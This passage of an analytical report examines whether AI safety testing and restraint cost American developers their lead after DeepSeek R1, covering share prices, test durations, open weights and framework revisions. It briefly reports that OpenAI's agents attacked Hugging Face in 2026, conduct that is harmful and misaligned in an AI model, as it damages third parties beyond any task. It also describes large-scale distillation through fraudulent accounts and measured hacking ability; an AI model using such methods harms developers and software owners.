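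Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a model release. Both windows were in earnings season, when company results also move prices. The July window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news can make a fall smaller as well as larger, so he doesn't regard the figures as upper limits either. He also calls the exact boundaries of the windows somewhat arbitrary.

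Zhao's study, a preliminary paper, deals with part of this problem. Instead of raw price changes it uses abnormal returns:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the share's usual response to market-wide movements

The expected return is based on three movements: the market as a whole, small companies relative to large ones, and cheap shares relative to expensive ones. Zhao added up the abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January. AI providers and their hardware suppliers together lost 4.6%. Zhao then split all other American companies by how often their managers had talked about generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. Those that had talked about it more, and so presumably had more use for it, gained 1.2% relative to the rest. The gain was worth about $200 billion across 733 companies, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day.

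The gain was larger for companies that were short of money, as one would expect if investors thought AI had become cheaper to use. It did not reverse over the following month. Zhao ran the same test on companies that had talked about tariffs, and on the days before the release, and found no effect in either case. The method can't remove the effects of news about individual companies, such as earnings reports, and the window includes the announcement of Stargate on 21 January. But Stargate was good news for hardware suppliers, so it would tend to make their loss look smaller than it was.

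### Kimi K3 and its rivals

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount after K3 as after R1, but the heaviest losses in Taboga's comparison were at two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 displaced it. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and none fell by more than 1.3%. K3 was not especially cheap, so investors had little reason to expect lower demand for chips. Taboga thinks they saw it as one more serious supplier at the existing price, which was worst for companies that sold similar products and had little other business.

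The contrast is less clear than it looks, because Taboga has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu or MiniMax. R1 might have hurt their shares just as much. The comparison is firmer for Nvidia, whose shares investors could sell on both occasions. They fell nearly four times as far in January 2025, in one day instead of two, even though investors were selling chip shares for other reasons in July 2026.

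### Demand for chips after the crash

Demand for AI chips did not fall. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion a year later, a rise of 86%. Spending plans grew too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

Economists call the usual explanation the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the consumption of coal. Greater efficiency reduces total spending only if use grows by a smaller factor than the price falls. If the price of an AI answer falls to a tenth, total spending halves when people ask for five times as many answers and doubles when they ask for twenty times as many.

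According to Taboga's figures, software developers sent 0.53 trillion tokens a week through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many different AI models, in January 2025 and 58 trillion in July 2026, about 109 times as many. The compute needed per token would have had to fall by 99% for the same number of chips to handle that traffic. Some of the growth must have come from OpenRouter attracting more customers, so it doesn't represent the growth in AI use as a whole. But people were also giving AI longer tasks, and reasoning models and agents (models that carry out a job in many steps) use far more tokens per task than a chatbot does.

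Some of the new AI use involved DeepSeek's own models. Zhao asked Chinese listed companies whether they used DeepSeek, on two websites where they answer investors' questions. Of the 925 that replied, 23% already used it and another 32% planned to. Developers also kept buying chips because, as Amodei had argued, they spend their savings on better models.

Pajot wrote in March 2025 that Nvidia had begun to recover as the Jevons argument gained acceptance in financial circles.

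Investors were wrong on 27 January if they expected the number of chips sold to fall. But a share price depends on how sales compare with expectations, and Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion before the crash because investors expected enormous growth. Sales could have grown by 86% and still been lower than they would have been without R1. That possibility probably deserves little weight, given how quickly use grew, but revenue figures alone can't rule it out.

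### No visible price for safety

Nothing in the pattern of share prices suggests that investors were reacting to safety restraint. If they had decided that safety tests and frameworks were making American developers lose to China, they would have sold shares in the most cautious developers and had little reason to single out Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them. If they had also expected the developers to drop their precautions and race, they would have expected more orders for chips, and Nvidia's shares should have risen.

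This evidence is weaker because two of the three developers with detailed safety frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private. The only one with publicly traded shares was Google DeepMind, through its parent, Alphabet. A handful of share prices on one day can't show whether investors penalized caution. Alphabet fell 4.2% while Meta, which gave its models' weights away, rose 1.9%, which would fit such a penalty, but Amazon had invested in Anthropic and did not fall, and Apple gained more than Meta. The falls in chip and power companies were much larger and are easier to explain.

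Broader research on AI and share prices doesn't show a penalty for safety either. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by four kinds of AI risk and tested whether shares that respond more strongly to each kind of news earn higher returns. This was reliably true only for news about misinformation. Shares that rose most with that news earned about half a percentage point a month more than those that rose least.

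That category turned out to follow AI policy more than misinformation. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets such news as making future rules clearer, and suggests that investors want extra return for holding shares that do badly when the rules are uncertain. If so, investors disliked not knowing what the rules would be, which doesn't mean they thought the rules cost too much. Shen didn't separately measure news about the safety of AI systems themselves, so the study can't show how investors regard a developer that tests for longer.

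### Pressure on the laboratories

Investors can also press a company directly, through its board, through the terms of a funding round, or through questions on an earnings call. OpenAI and Anthropic held no public earnings calls in early 2025, so an investor who wanted less testing after R1 could have asked for it privately. More information about investor pressure is available from 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, though much of it is prediction.

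Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* described a hypothetical in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot and analysts decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe. These forecasts are reasonable, but none of the three articles reports that investors have actually applied such pressure.

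Shareholders will have little formal power over Anthropic's decisions. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, a trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Investors may have more influence through Anthropic's need for money. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of what it had committed to spend on compute. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or investors, so Anthropic has reason to care what investors think of its caution.

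Mowshowitz believes this already shows in the document. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow development unless the rest of the industry does the same. But Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that, days after filing its first, confidential papers to sell shares, Anthropic suggested slowing AI development if its competitors agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown.

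Investors also have reasons to want more safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and of an accident so large that the insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The company also said that the government had labelled it a national security risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that it now expected some customers might delay buying or not buy at all. This harm came from restraint in how a customer could use the models, and was unrelated to R1 or to a slow release.

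## Whether safety measures had slowed Western developers

Share prices are at best indirect evidence of how far caution had set Western developers back. Release dates are more direct evidence, because a safety test slows a developer only if it holds back a model that is otherwise ready. By January 2025, safety testing had probably delayed OpenAI's reasoning models by a few weeks, and American law had added almost nothing to that delay. Some restraint protected American developers' lead by making their models harder to copy. The best evidence that caution put them at a disadvantage comes from the market for open-weight models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had largely left to others.

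### How long the tests took

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. The American and British safety institutes jointly tested o1 before the December release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their time with the model only as "a limited period of access". Their staff first ran the tests on a small set of tasks and fixed the problems they found. They then ran the full set, fixed more faults and ran it again. They wrote that they could have reached clearer conclusions with a longer evaluation.

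The institutes tested an unfinished version of o1 that made mistakes when using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. OpenAI was therefore probably still working on o1 during the tests, which may have delayed the release by less than their full length. Customers had already had o1-preview for twelve weeks when o1 was released, so any delay held back an improved version of a product already on sale.

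The argument that safety measures caused a damaging delay is stronger for o3. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and the same day invited safety researchers to try its forthcoming models (*Early Access Terms*, 2024), with applications due by 10 January (*Early access for safety testing*). VentureBeat reported that Altman expected o3-mini by the end of January and o3 "shortly after that". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, six weeks after the announcement. It did not release o3 until 16 April (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*), 117 days after announcing it.

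Safety testing can explain only part of the 117 days, though a critic of restraint could count them all as a safety delay. OpenAI's system card for o3, which describes the company's safety tests, says that METR's work on o3 and a smaller model "spanned 15 days". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that testers had only days. The system card also says that outside testers received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates, so OpenAI was still changing the model after it first gave them access.

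DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, only 31 days after OpenAI announced o3, which was still unreleased. Even if OpenAI could have released o3 on the day it was announced, testing had delayed it by at most a month by then. The delay did make the American lead look smaller than it was. Altman said on 30 January that R1 was at a level OpenAI had reached "quite some time ago", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*. He had an interest in saying so, but the scores he had already announced for o3 support his claim.

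Testing had once taken much longer, with The Decoder reporting six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That delay would have held back o1 only if OpenAI had stopped developing new models while it tested GPT-4, which seems unlikely, though a delay that long would matter a great deal if it happened with every model. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leadership over safety, according to Windows Central. He complained that safety had taken a back seat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was holding the company back.

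Testing early versions of a model delays its release less, but the results may not apply to the version the public gets. A former OpenAI employee called this bad practice, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI said the versions it had tested were nearly identical to the final ones.

### What the law added

In January 2025, an American company with a finished model could release it at home without asking any safety regulator. President Biden's order imposed only reporting duties, and the EU's duties and SB 1047 were not in force. Reports take staff time, and a company may plan around laws it expects, but neither would have delayed o1 for long.

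### Weeks of testing against months of lead

As an illustration, if OpenAI had skipped a test and released its model earlier by the full length of the delay, and DeepSeek had kept to its own dates, the American lead would have been longer by the same number of days. The table gives the increase for R1's lag of 130 days, and for the 7 to 10 months by which Amodei thought V3 was behind.

| Assumed delay | Lag of 130 days | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
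|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (METR's work on o3) | +12% | +7% | +5% |
| 42 days (the whole wait for o3-mini) | +32% | +20% | +14% |
| 117 days (the whole wait for o3) | +90% | +55% | +38% |

Removing a 15-day delay would have extended a seven-month lead to seven and a half months, and removing a 42-day delay would have extended it to a little over eight. The second gain is noticeable, but 42 days is an upper limit for o3-mini, since OpenAI presumably spent some of that time preparing the product. The argument that safety had squandered the lead would hold only if something like the last row were true, and the evidence on o3 doesn't support that.

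The calculation leaves out the researchers and compute that safety work took away from building the next model. Outsiders can't easily estimate that loss, which could be larger than the delay itself.

It also assumes that DeepSeek would have released R1 on the same day whatever OpenAI did, which is generous to the critics. If DeepSeek learned from American releases, an earlier o1 would have helped it to finish R1 earlier. Roughly:

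lead lost to a delay = length of the delay × (1 − share of the rival's progress that depends on the release)

If DeepSeek's progress did not depend on seeing o1, a 15-day delay in releasing o1 would have shortened OpenAI's lead by 15 days. If half of it depended on seeing o1, the delay would have shortened the lead by about a week. If all of it did, the lead would have stayed the same, although customers would still have received o1 later.

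A pause in training delays every model that follows. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. That pause may well have delayed OpenAI more than the tests of o1 did, but it came a year and a half after R1's release.

### Research, engineering and chips

How much DeepSeek depended on American releases is hard to say, because it caught up in several ways at once.

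DeepSeek started from published research. Its V3 model is a Transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that all the leading language models use. V3 is also a mixture of experts, a network of many parts that uses only a few of them for any one token, and that idea was public too. More restraint in publishing research would probably have lengthened the American laboratories' lead. By 2024, though, they were already keeping their newest methods secret, and they had commercial reasons to do so.

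OpenAI also kept o1's training method secret, but the release of o1-preview showed everyone that reasoning models worked. Longer testing before release would have delayed that evidence. DeepSeek may not have needed it, since Amodei wrote that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found in 2024 that reinforcement learning greatly improved results in mathematics and coding.

DeepSeek's engineers would have been just as good if OpenAI had tested less. Amodei, who was not inclined to flatter a competitor, called their innovations "genuine and impressive" and singled out two: taking the mixture of experts further than anyone had before, and better management of the key-value cache. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. It fills up a chip's memory as the text gets longer, so managing it well makes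 a model cheaper to run. To the extent that R1 came from this work, each week of American testing did shorten the American lead by a week, and the critics are right about the direction of the effect. But for their argument to hold, testing would have to have caused many more weeks of delay than anyone has found.

DeepSeek's access to chips depended on export controls, and spending less time on testing o1 would not have reduced it. Amodei thought DeepSeek's H800s had probably reached China before the United States banned their export there in October 2023. He added that any H100s it had must have been smuggled, although Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules. An earlier ban on the H800 would probably have lengthened the American lead.

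### Distillation

DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of American models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was investigating whether DeepSeek had "improperly distilled" its models, which its terms of service forbid for anyone building a competitor. Altman seemed relaxed about the practice. "People will distill our models," he said on 30 January. "Whatever, that's fine." *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) mentions indications that DeepSeek used outputs from o1 to begin training R1 to reason. Amodei took no position on the reports of distillation.

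The accusations had become much more specific by February 2026. Taboga reports that Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of extracting data from Claude on an industrial scale, through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, tool use and long multi-step tasks, the areas in which Kimi K3 later did best. The claims remain disputed. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, and the 2026 accusations don't establish how DeepSeek trained R1.

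If distillation did matter, OpenAI protected some of its lead by hiding o1's reasoning. A rival that collects only o1's answers can check its own model's work against them, but a rival that also collects the reasoning can train its model to reason in the same way. Taboga points out that hiding the reasoning makes copying more expensive but not ordinary use. OpenAI had competitive as well as safety reasons for hiding it, so this protection cannot be credited to safety alone.

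A company that checks its customers' identities, watches for unusual use and closes suspicious accounts can catch people trying to copy its model as well as people trying to build a weapon. Dropping these checks to move faster would have made distillation easier. Releasing each model sooner would also have made it easier, because rivals need access to a model before they can copy it.

Taboga also doubts that a rival can copy everything in this way. A model that learns by imitation sees only the situations its teacher got into. When it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has no example of how to recover. If the chance of a wrong step is ε each time, and the chances are independent, then over a task of T steps:

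chance of at least one wrong step = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

With a 1% chance of error per step, about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks will contain an error. A distilled model should therefore do well on exam questions and worse on long tasks. CAISI found that pattern in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but exams that had become too easy could also explain it.

### The cost of keeping weights private

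Closed weights are where restraint most plausibly hurt American companies, though in market share more than in time. Taboga estimates how much of the traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
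| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' traffic grew almost fortyfold, but they lost share because the market grew much faster. Nearly all of that loss came in the first half of 2026, a year or more after R1, when customers could choose from several strong Chinese open-weight models. The other 77% includes open models from American companies as well as Chinese models. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so companies with long contracts and more complicated systems have probably moved less.

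Price explains part of the shift. Taboga mentions a start-up called Lindy that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Lindy might have stayed with a closed model if it had been cheaper. Other customers need the weights. Goldman's examples are a financial company that doesn't want its customers' data to leave its own computers, and a manufacturer that wants AI in machines with no internet connection. OpenAI had nothing to offer these customers, however good or cheap its models were.

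On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, Altman said in answer to questions on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a different strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) also quotes him as saying that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue was "not our current highest priority". Asked about DeepSeek, he said OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years.

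On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within months, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. People in the industry told Goldman that DeepSeek was only one of the reasons. Customers also wanted models they could adapt and run themselves, and Meta had become the leading Western supplier of them. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, did not see the decision as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He also thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides" by calling open models risky while promising to release one.

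In July 2025, a few days before OpenAI planned to release its open-weight GPT-OSS models, Altman postponed the release, citing the need for more safety tests. OpenAI published the models on 5 August, after a short delay of about three weeks. The extra testing made more sense than it would have for a closed model, because OpenAI could not withdraw the weights if it found a problem later.

OpenAI remained secretive about its best models after releasing GPT-OSS. Taboga describes the GPT-OSS family as very fast models that need little equipment, some small enough for a home computer. Rao had predicted that OpenAI would hold back its best models, because it couldn't publish one that competed with those it sold. Commercial interest would thus have kept the strongest weights private even if nobody at OpenAI had worried about safety, so safety restraint explains only part of the lost market share.

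Publishing their best weights might have won American companies more users, but it would also have given up some of their lead over DeepSeek. OpenAI had earlier argued that Chinese companies would use open American models to improve their own, and those companies would have had little reason not to. People who blamed caution for the loss of both the lead and the open-weight market therefore wanted two goals that partly conflict.

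### What restraint cost Moonshot

The Chinese company Moonshot has published one of the few direct measurements of how much a safety measure reduces a model's capabilities. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

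Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. For each task, the models got a short hint and the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The older K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 4 November, therefore kept most of the new hacking ability.

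The cuts don't seem to have hurt the model's other abilities much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot gave no coding score for the uncut version, so the cuts may still have lowered the score by a few points. The company ran the hacking test itself. People who use AI to find flaws in their own software would miss the lost ability.

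Moonshot's decision also weakens the assumption that only Western developers restrain their models. The company said it didn't want open-weight models to advance AI's cyberattack capabilities, and it gave up a competitive advantage to avoid that. DeepSeek reported that its V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the full K3.1 Pro would have beaten it, but the version Moonshot released did not.

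## Whether the laboratories released faster and tested less

Western developers could have cut safety tests after R1 even if the tests had taken little time before it. Sam Altman seemed to promise something similar on the night of 27 January 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The Standard took him to mean that OpenAI would speed up some upcoming products, though he didn't name any. As far as outsiders can tell, almost nothing came out earlier than planned. OpenAI did spend less time on safety tests in 2025 than it once had, but much of that drop came before R1, and the fullest account attributes the drop to competition with other American companies.

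### What came out early

OpenAI had planned to release o3-mini before DeepSeek-R1 came out, although the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the company "responded to DeepSeek-R1 by releasing o3-mini". When Altman announced the model in December, he planned to launch it around the end of January, as Quartz reported at the time. On 17 January, three days before R1, he thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety and wrote that OpenAI had settled on a final version and would release it in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January, with a safety report dated the same day.

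Altman had also decided before R1 not to wait for government rules. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks*, he said in the week of the December announcement that he would prefer a federal testing framework before new reasoning models came out. He then set a January release date without such a framework in place.

The table lists the main releases by five leading American developers from Altman's post to the end of May 2025, with any release date the company had announced before R1.

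| Release | Date given before R1 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | about the end of January | 31 January |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | none | 2 February |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, full release (Google) | January | 5 February |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | end of 2024 | 17 February |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | none | 24 February |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | none | 27 February |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental (Google) | none | 25 March |
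| Llama 4 (Meta) | early 2025 | 5 April |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | none | 14 April |
| o3 (OpenAI) | shortly after o3-mini | 16 April |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | none | 22 May |

Five of the eleven releases had an earlier target date, and none of the five came out before it. Grok 3 was about seven weeks late. The history of o3 is especially hard to reconcile with a rush to release. On 12 February, when the pressure from R1 should have been near its strongest, Altman said OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it by itself, though he changed his mind in April.

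Deep Research is the best candidate for a release that Altman brought forward. It came out six days after his post, and OpenAI had not previously announced a date for it. It ran on a version of o3, so customers on the $200-a-month plan could use that model 44 days after its announcement instead of 117. OpenAI released it without the usual system card, which followed 23 days later, on 25 February. The Center for AI Safety thought that releasing it without one broke OpenAI's voluntary promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". A company in a hurry might well behave like this, but Google had released a tool with the same purpose and name in December, so OpenAI had reason to hurry because of an American competitor as well as DeepSeek.

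R1's effect is easier to see in what OpenAI gave its users. On 23 January, when DeepSeek's app was offering R1 for free, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. On 31 January OpenAI promised to show users a more detailed version of its models' reasoning, and credited R1 for the change of mind. The second change slightly weakened OpenAI's protection against distillation, but neither change shortened a safety test.

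Public release dates can settle only part of the question. After R1, OpenAI might have moved up the release of GPT-4.5 or GPT-4.1 by several weeks without anyone outside the company knowing.

### How long OpenAI tested

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people, whom TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff or outside testers. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one current tester called the change "reckless" and thought this was the time for more caution.

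The tests may have become less thorough as well as shorter. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still contain a good deal of information about making one, so OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained to reveal more of what someone misusing the model could get. This requires custom data and outside experts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models, and that o3-mini's safety report included such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model.

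OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its work on safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later, OpenAI's updated safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gave a fuller explanation. It said that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve a model without a major new training run, so the company could release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

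There are some grounds for testing each model for less time. Between o3-mini and o3, OpenAI released five products in 75 days, or about one every 19 days. At that pace, testing each for six months would have meant testing nine or ten at once. Successive versions also differ less from one another than GPT-4 did from GPT-3.5, so there is less that is new to find. But OpenAI chose the pace of its releases. Under the new framework, every covered model goes through the automated tests, while human experts do their slower work only when the company's internal safety group asks for it. Much therefore depends on whether the automated tests show when a model needs a closer look.

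Testing time had also started to shrink well before R1. In July 2024 OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that they had had only one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its launch that May. The American and British institutes complained of limited time with o1 that autumn, and METR had 15 days with o3 in the spring of 2025. Different groups ran different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that January 2025 was the turning point.

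Summaries of the Financial Times report differ on whom OpenAI was racing. The Decoder cites the newspaper's sources, who said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and City AM names the same three companies. TechBriefly says OpenAI was responding particularly to open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) also mentions DeepSeek, but when describing the market in general, and doesn't attribute the point to the testers. The Decoder's version deserves more weight because it is the most detailed and the clearest about who said what.

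### Releases without a safety report

At least four of the eleven releases in the table, including Deep Research, reached the public without a timely safety report. Google described its March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and published a first, rather thin report about three weeks later. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was not a frontier model. xAI published none with Grok 3. OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and o3 and both of Anthropic's models came with reports on the day of release.

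In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it said it had done for Deep Research and others. But it had published the Deep Research findings three weeks after releasing the product, and it had released GPT-4.1 without a report the day before the announcement.

A company that releases a model without a safety report may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't check them while the model is new, when a warning would be most useful. Writing up existing results should take days, so skipping the report gains the company very little time on its competitors, whether they are in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Neglect, or reluctance to publish awkward results, would explain the missing report about as well as competitive pressure.

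### Google's weapons pledge

Companies also changed their written commitments. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release, Google removed two pledges from its AI principles. According to Newsio (2025), one had ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to cause or directly facilitate injury. The other had ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google had adopted the principles in 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to help weapons identify targets.

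Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (Fortune, 2025) and said they believed "democracies should lead in AI development" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). They named neither China nor DeepSeek, but their wording implies a rival, most obviously China. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) reports that they also argued AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into something almost as common as the mobile phone. That growth is a good reason to revise a set of principles, but it doesn't explain why the revision should allow weapons.

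The date fits a reaction to American rivals at least as well as a reaction to R1. In the last two months of 2024, Meta opened its models to US defence agencies, Anthropic agreed to supply its models to those agencies through the software company Palantir, and OpenAI formed a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Google's pledge kept it out of a business that three competitors had just entered. Google also changed its principles about two weeks after R1's release, and a company of its size seldom makes such a change that quickly.

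The pledge concerned the purposes for which Google would build AI, and dropping it didn't speed up any model's release. On the same day, Google DeepMind made a more relevant change by updating its safety framework. Under the new version, Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added a more specific condition of this kind on 15 April. Its framework covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in AI research itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A section headed "Marginal risk" deals with a competitor that develops or releases a model above one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in the same area,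 on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to prove it.

The announcement described the trigger more narrowly, as a competitor *releasing* a high-risk system. Under the wording of the framework, developing one is enough.

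Neither version of the clause names DeepSeek or China. OpenAI referred to "another frontier AI model developer" and listed the growing number of frontier laboratories among the circumstances behind the update. Elsewhere in the framework, it named Anthropic and Meta as sources of some of its ideas.

R1 could hardly have triggered the clause. To reach the High threshold for biology, a model must give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that even its own best models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, and R1 was weaker than those models. But a developer that publishes its weights and puts little effort into protections could trigger the clause later, and DeepSeek had just shown how close such a developer could get.

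The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Once anyone can download an unprotected model that helps with biological weapons, ChatGPT's refusal protects far fewer people. But every developer can reason the same way, and each may find that its own relaxation adds only a little danger, even if ten relaxations together add a lot. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor sets a limit, but that limit may be only just above the standard of the least careful company.

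Besides adding the clause, OpenAI loosened its framework by no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025) put this change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said, without mentioning competitors, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would cover it.

### Anthropic's revision of 2026

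Anthropic made the larger change ten months later. It had presented its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that implied promise. It turned the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

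This policy doesn't name DeepSeek or China either. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told the press that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One of its executives told Time, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The executive probably meant OpenAI and Google, since the Chinese companies were some months behind. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

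Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in its announcement: the political climate had turned against regulation, and it had proved very hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A trial in a real laboratory might have resolved the question, but such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The pace of releases, much of it due to Anthropic itself, was directly undermining the tests.

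According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances from the beginning. The first version, from September 2023, allowed this in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version also allowed it if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Both versions came before R1, and the second is close to the clause OpenAI adopted six months later, so R1 is much less necessary to explain that clause.

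Under the 2026 version, Anthropic starts with lower future requirements and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strict requirements that it could relax if competitors fell short. The change left existing protections in place. Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first but later came to agree with it, had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They add that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive measures.

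Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models in two situations, both involving models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then match their standard, and will delay its own model until it can.

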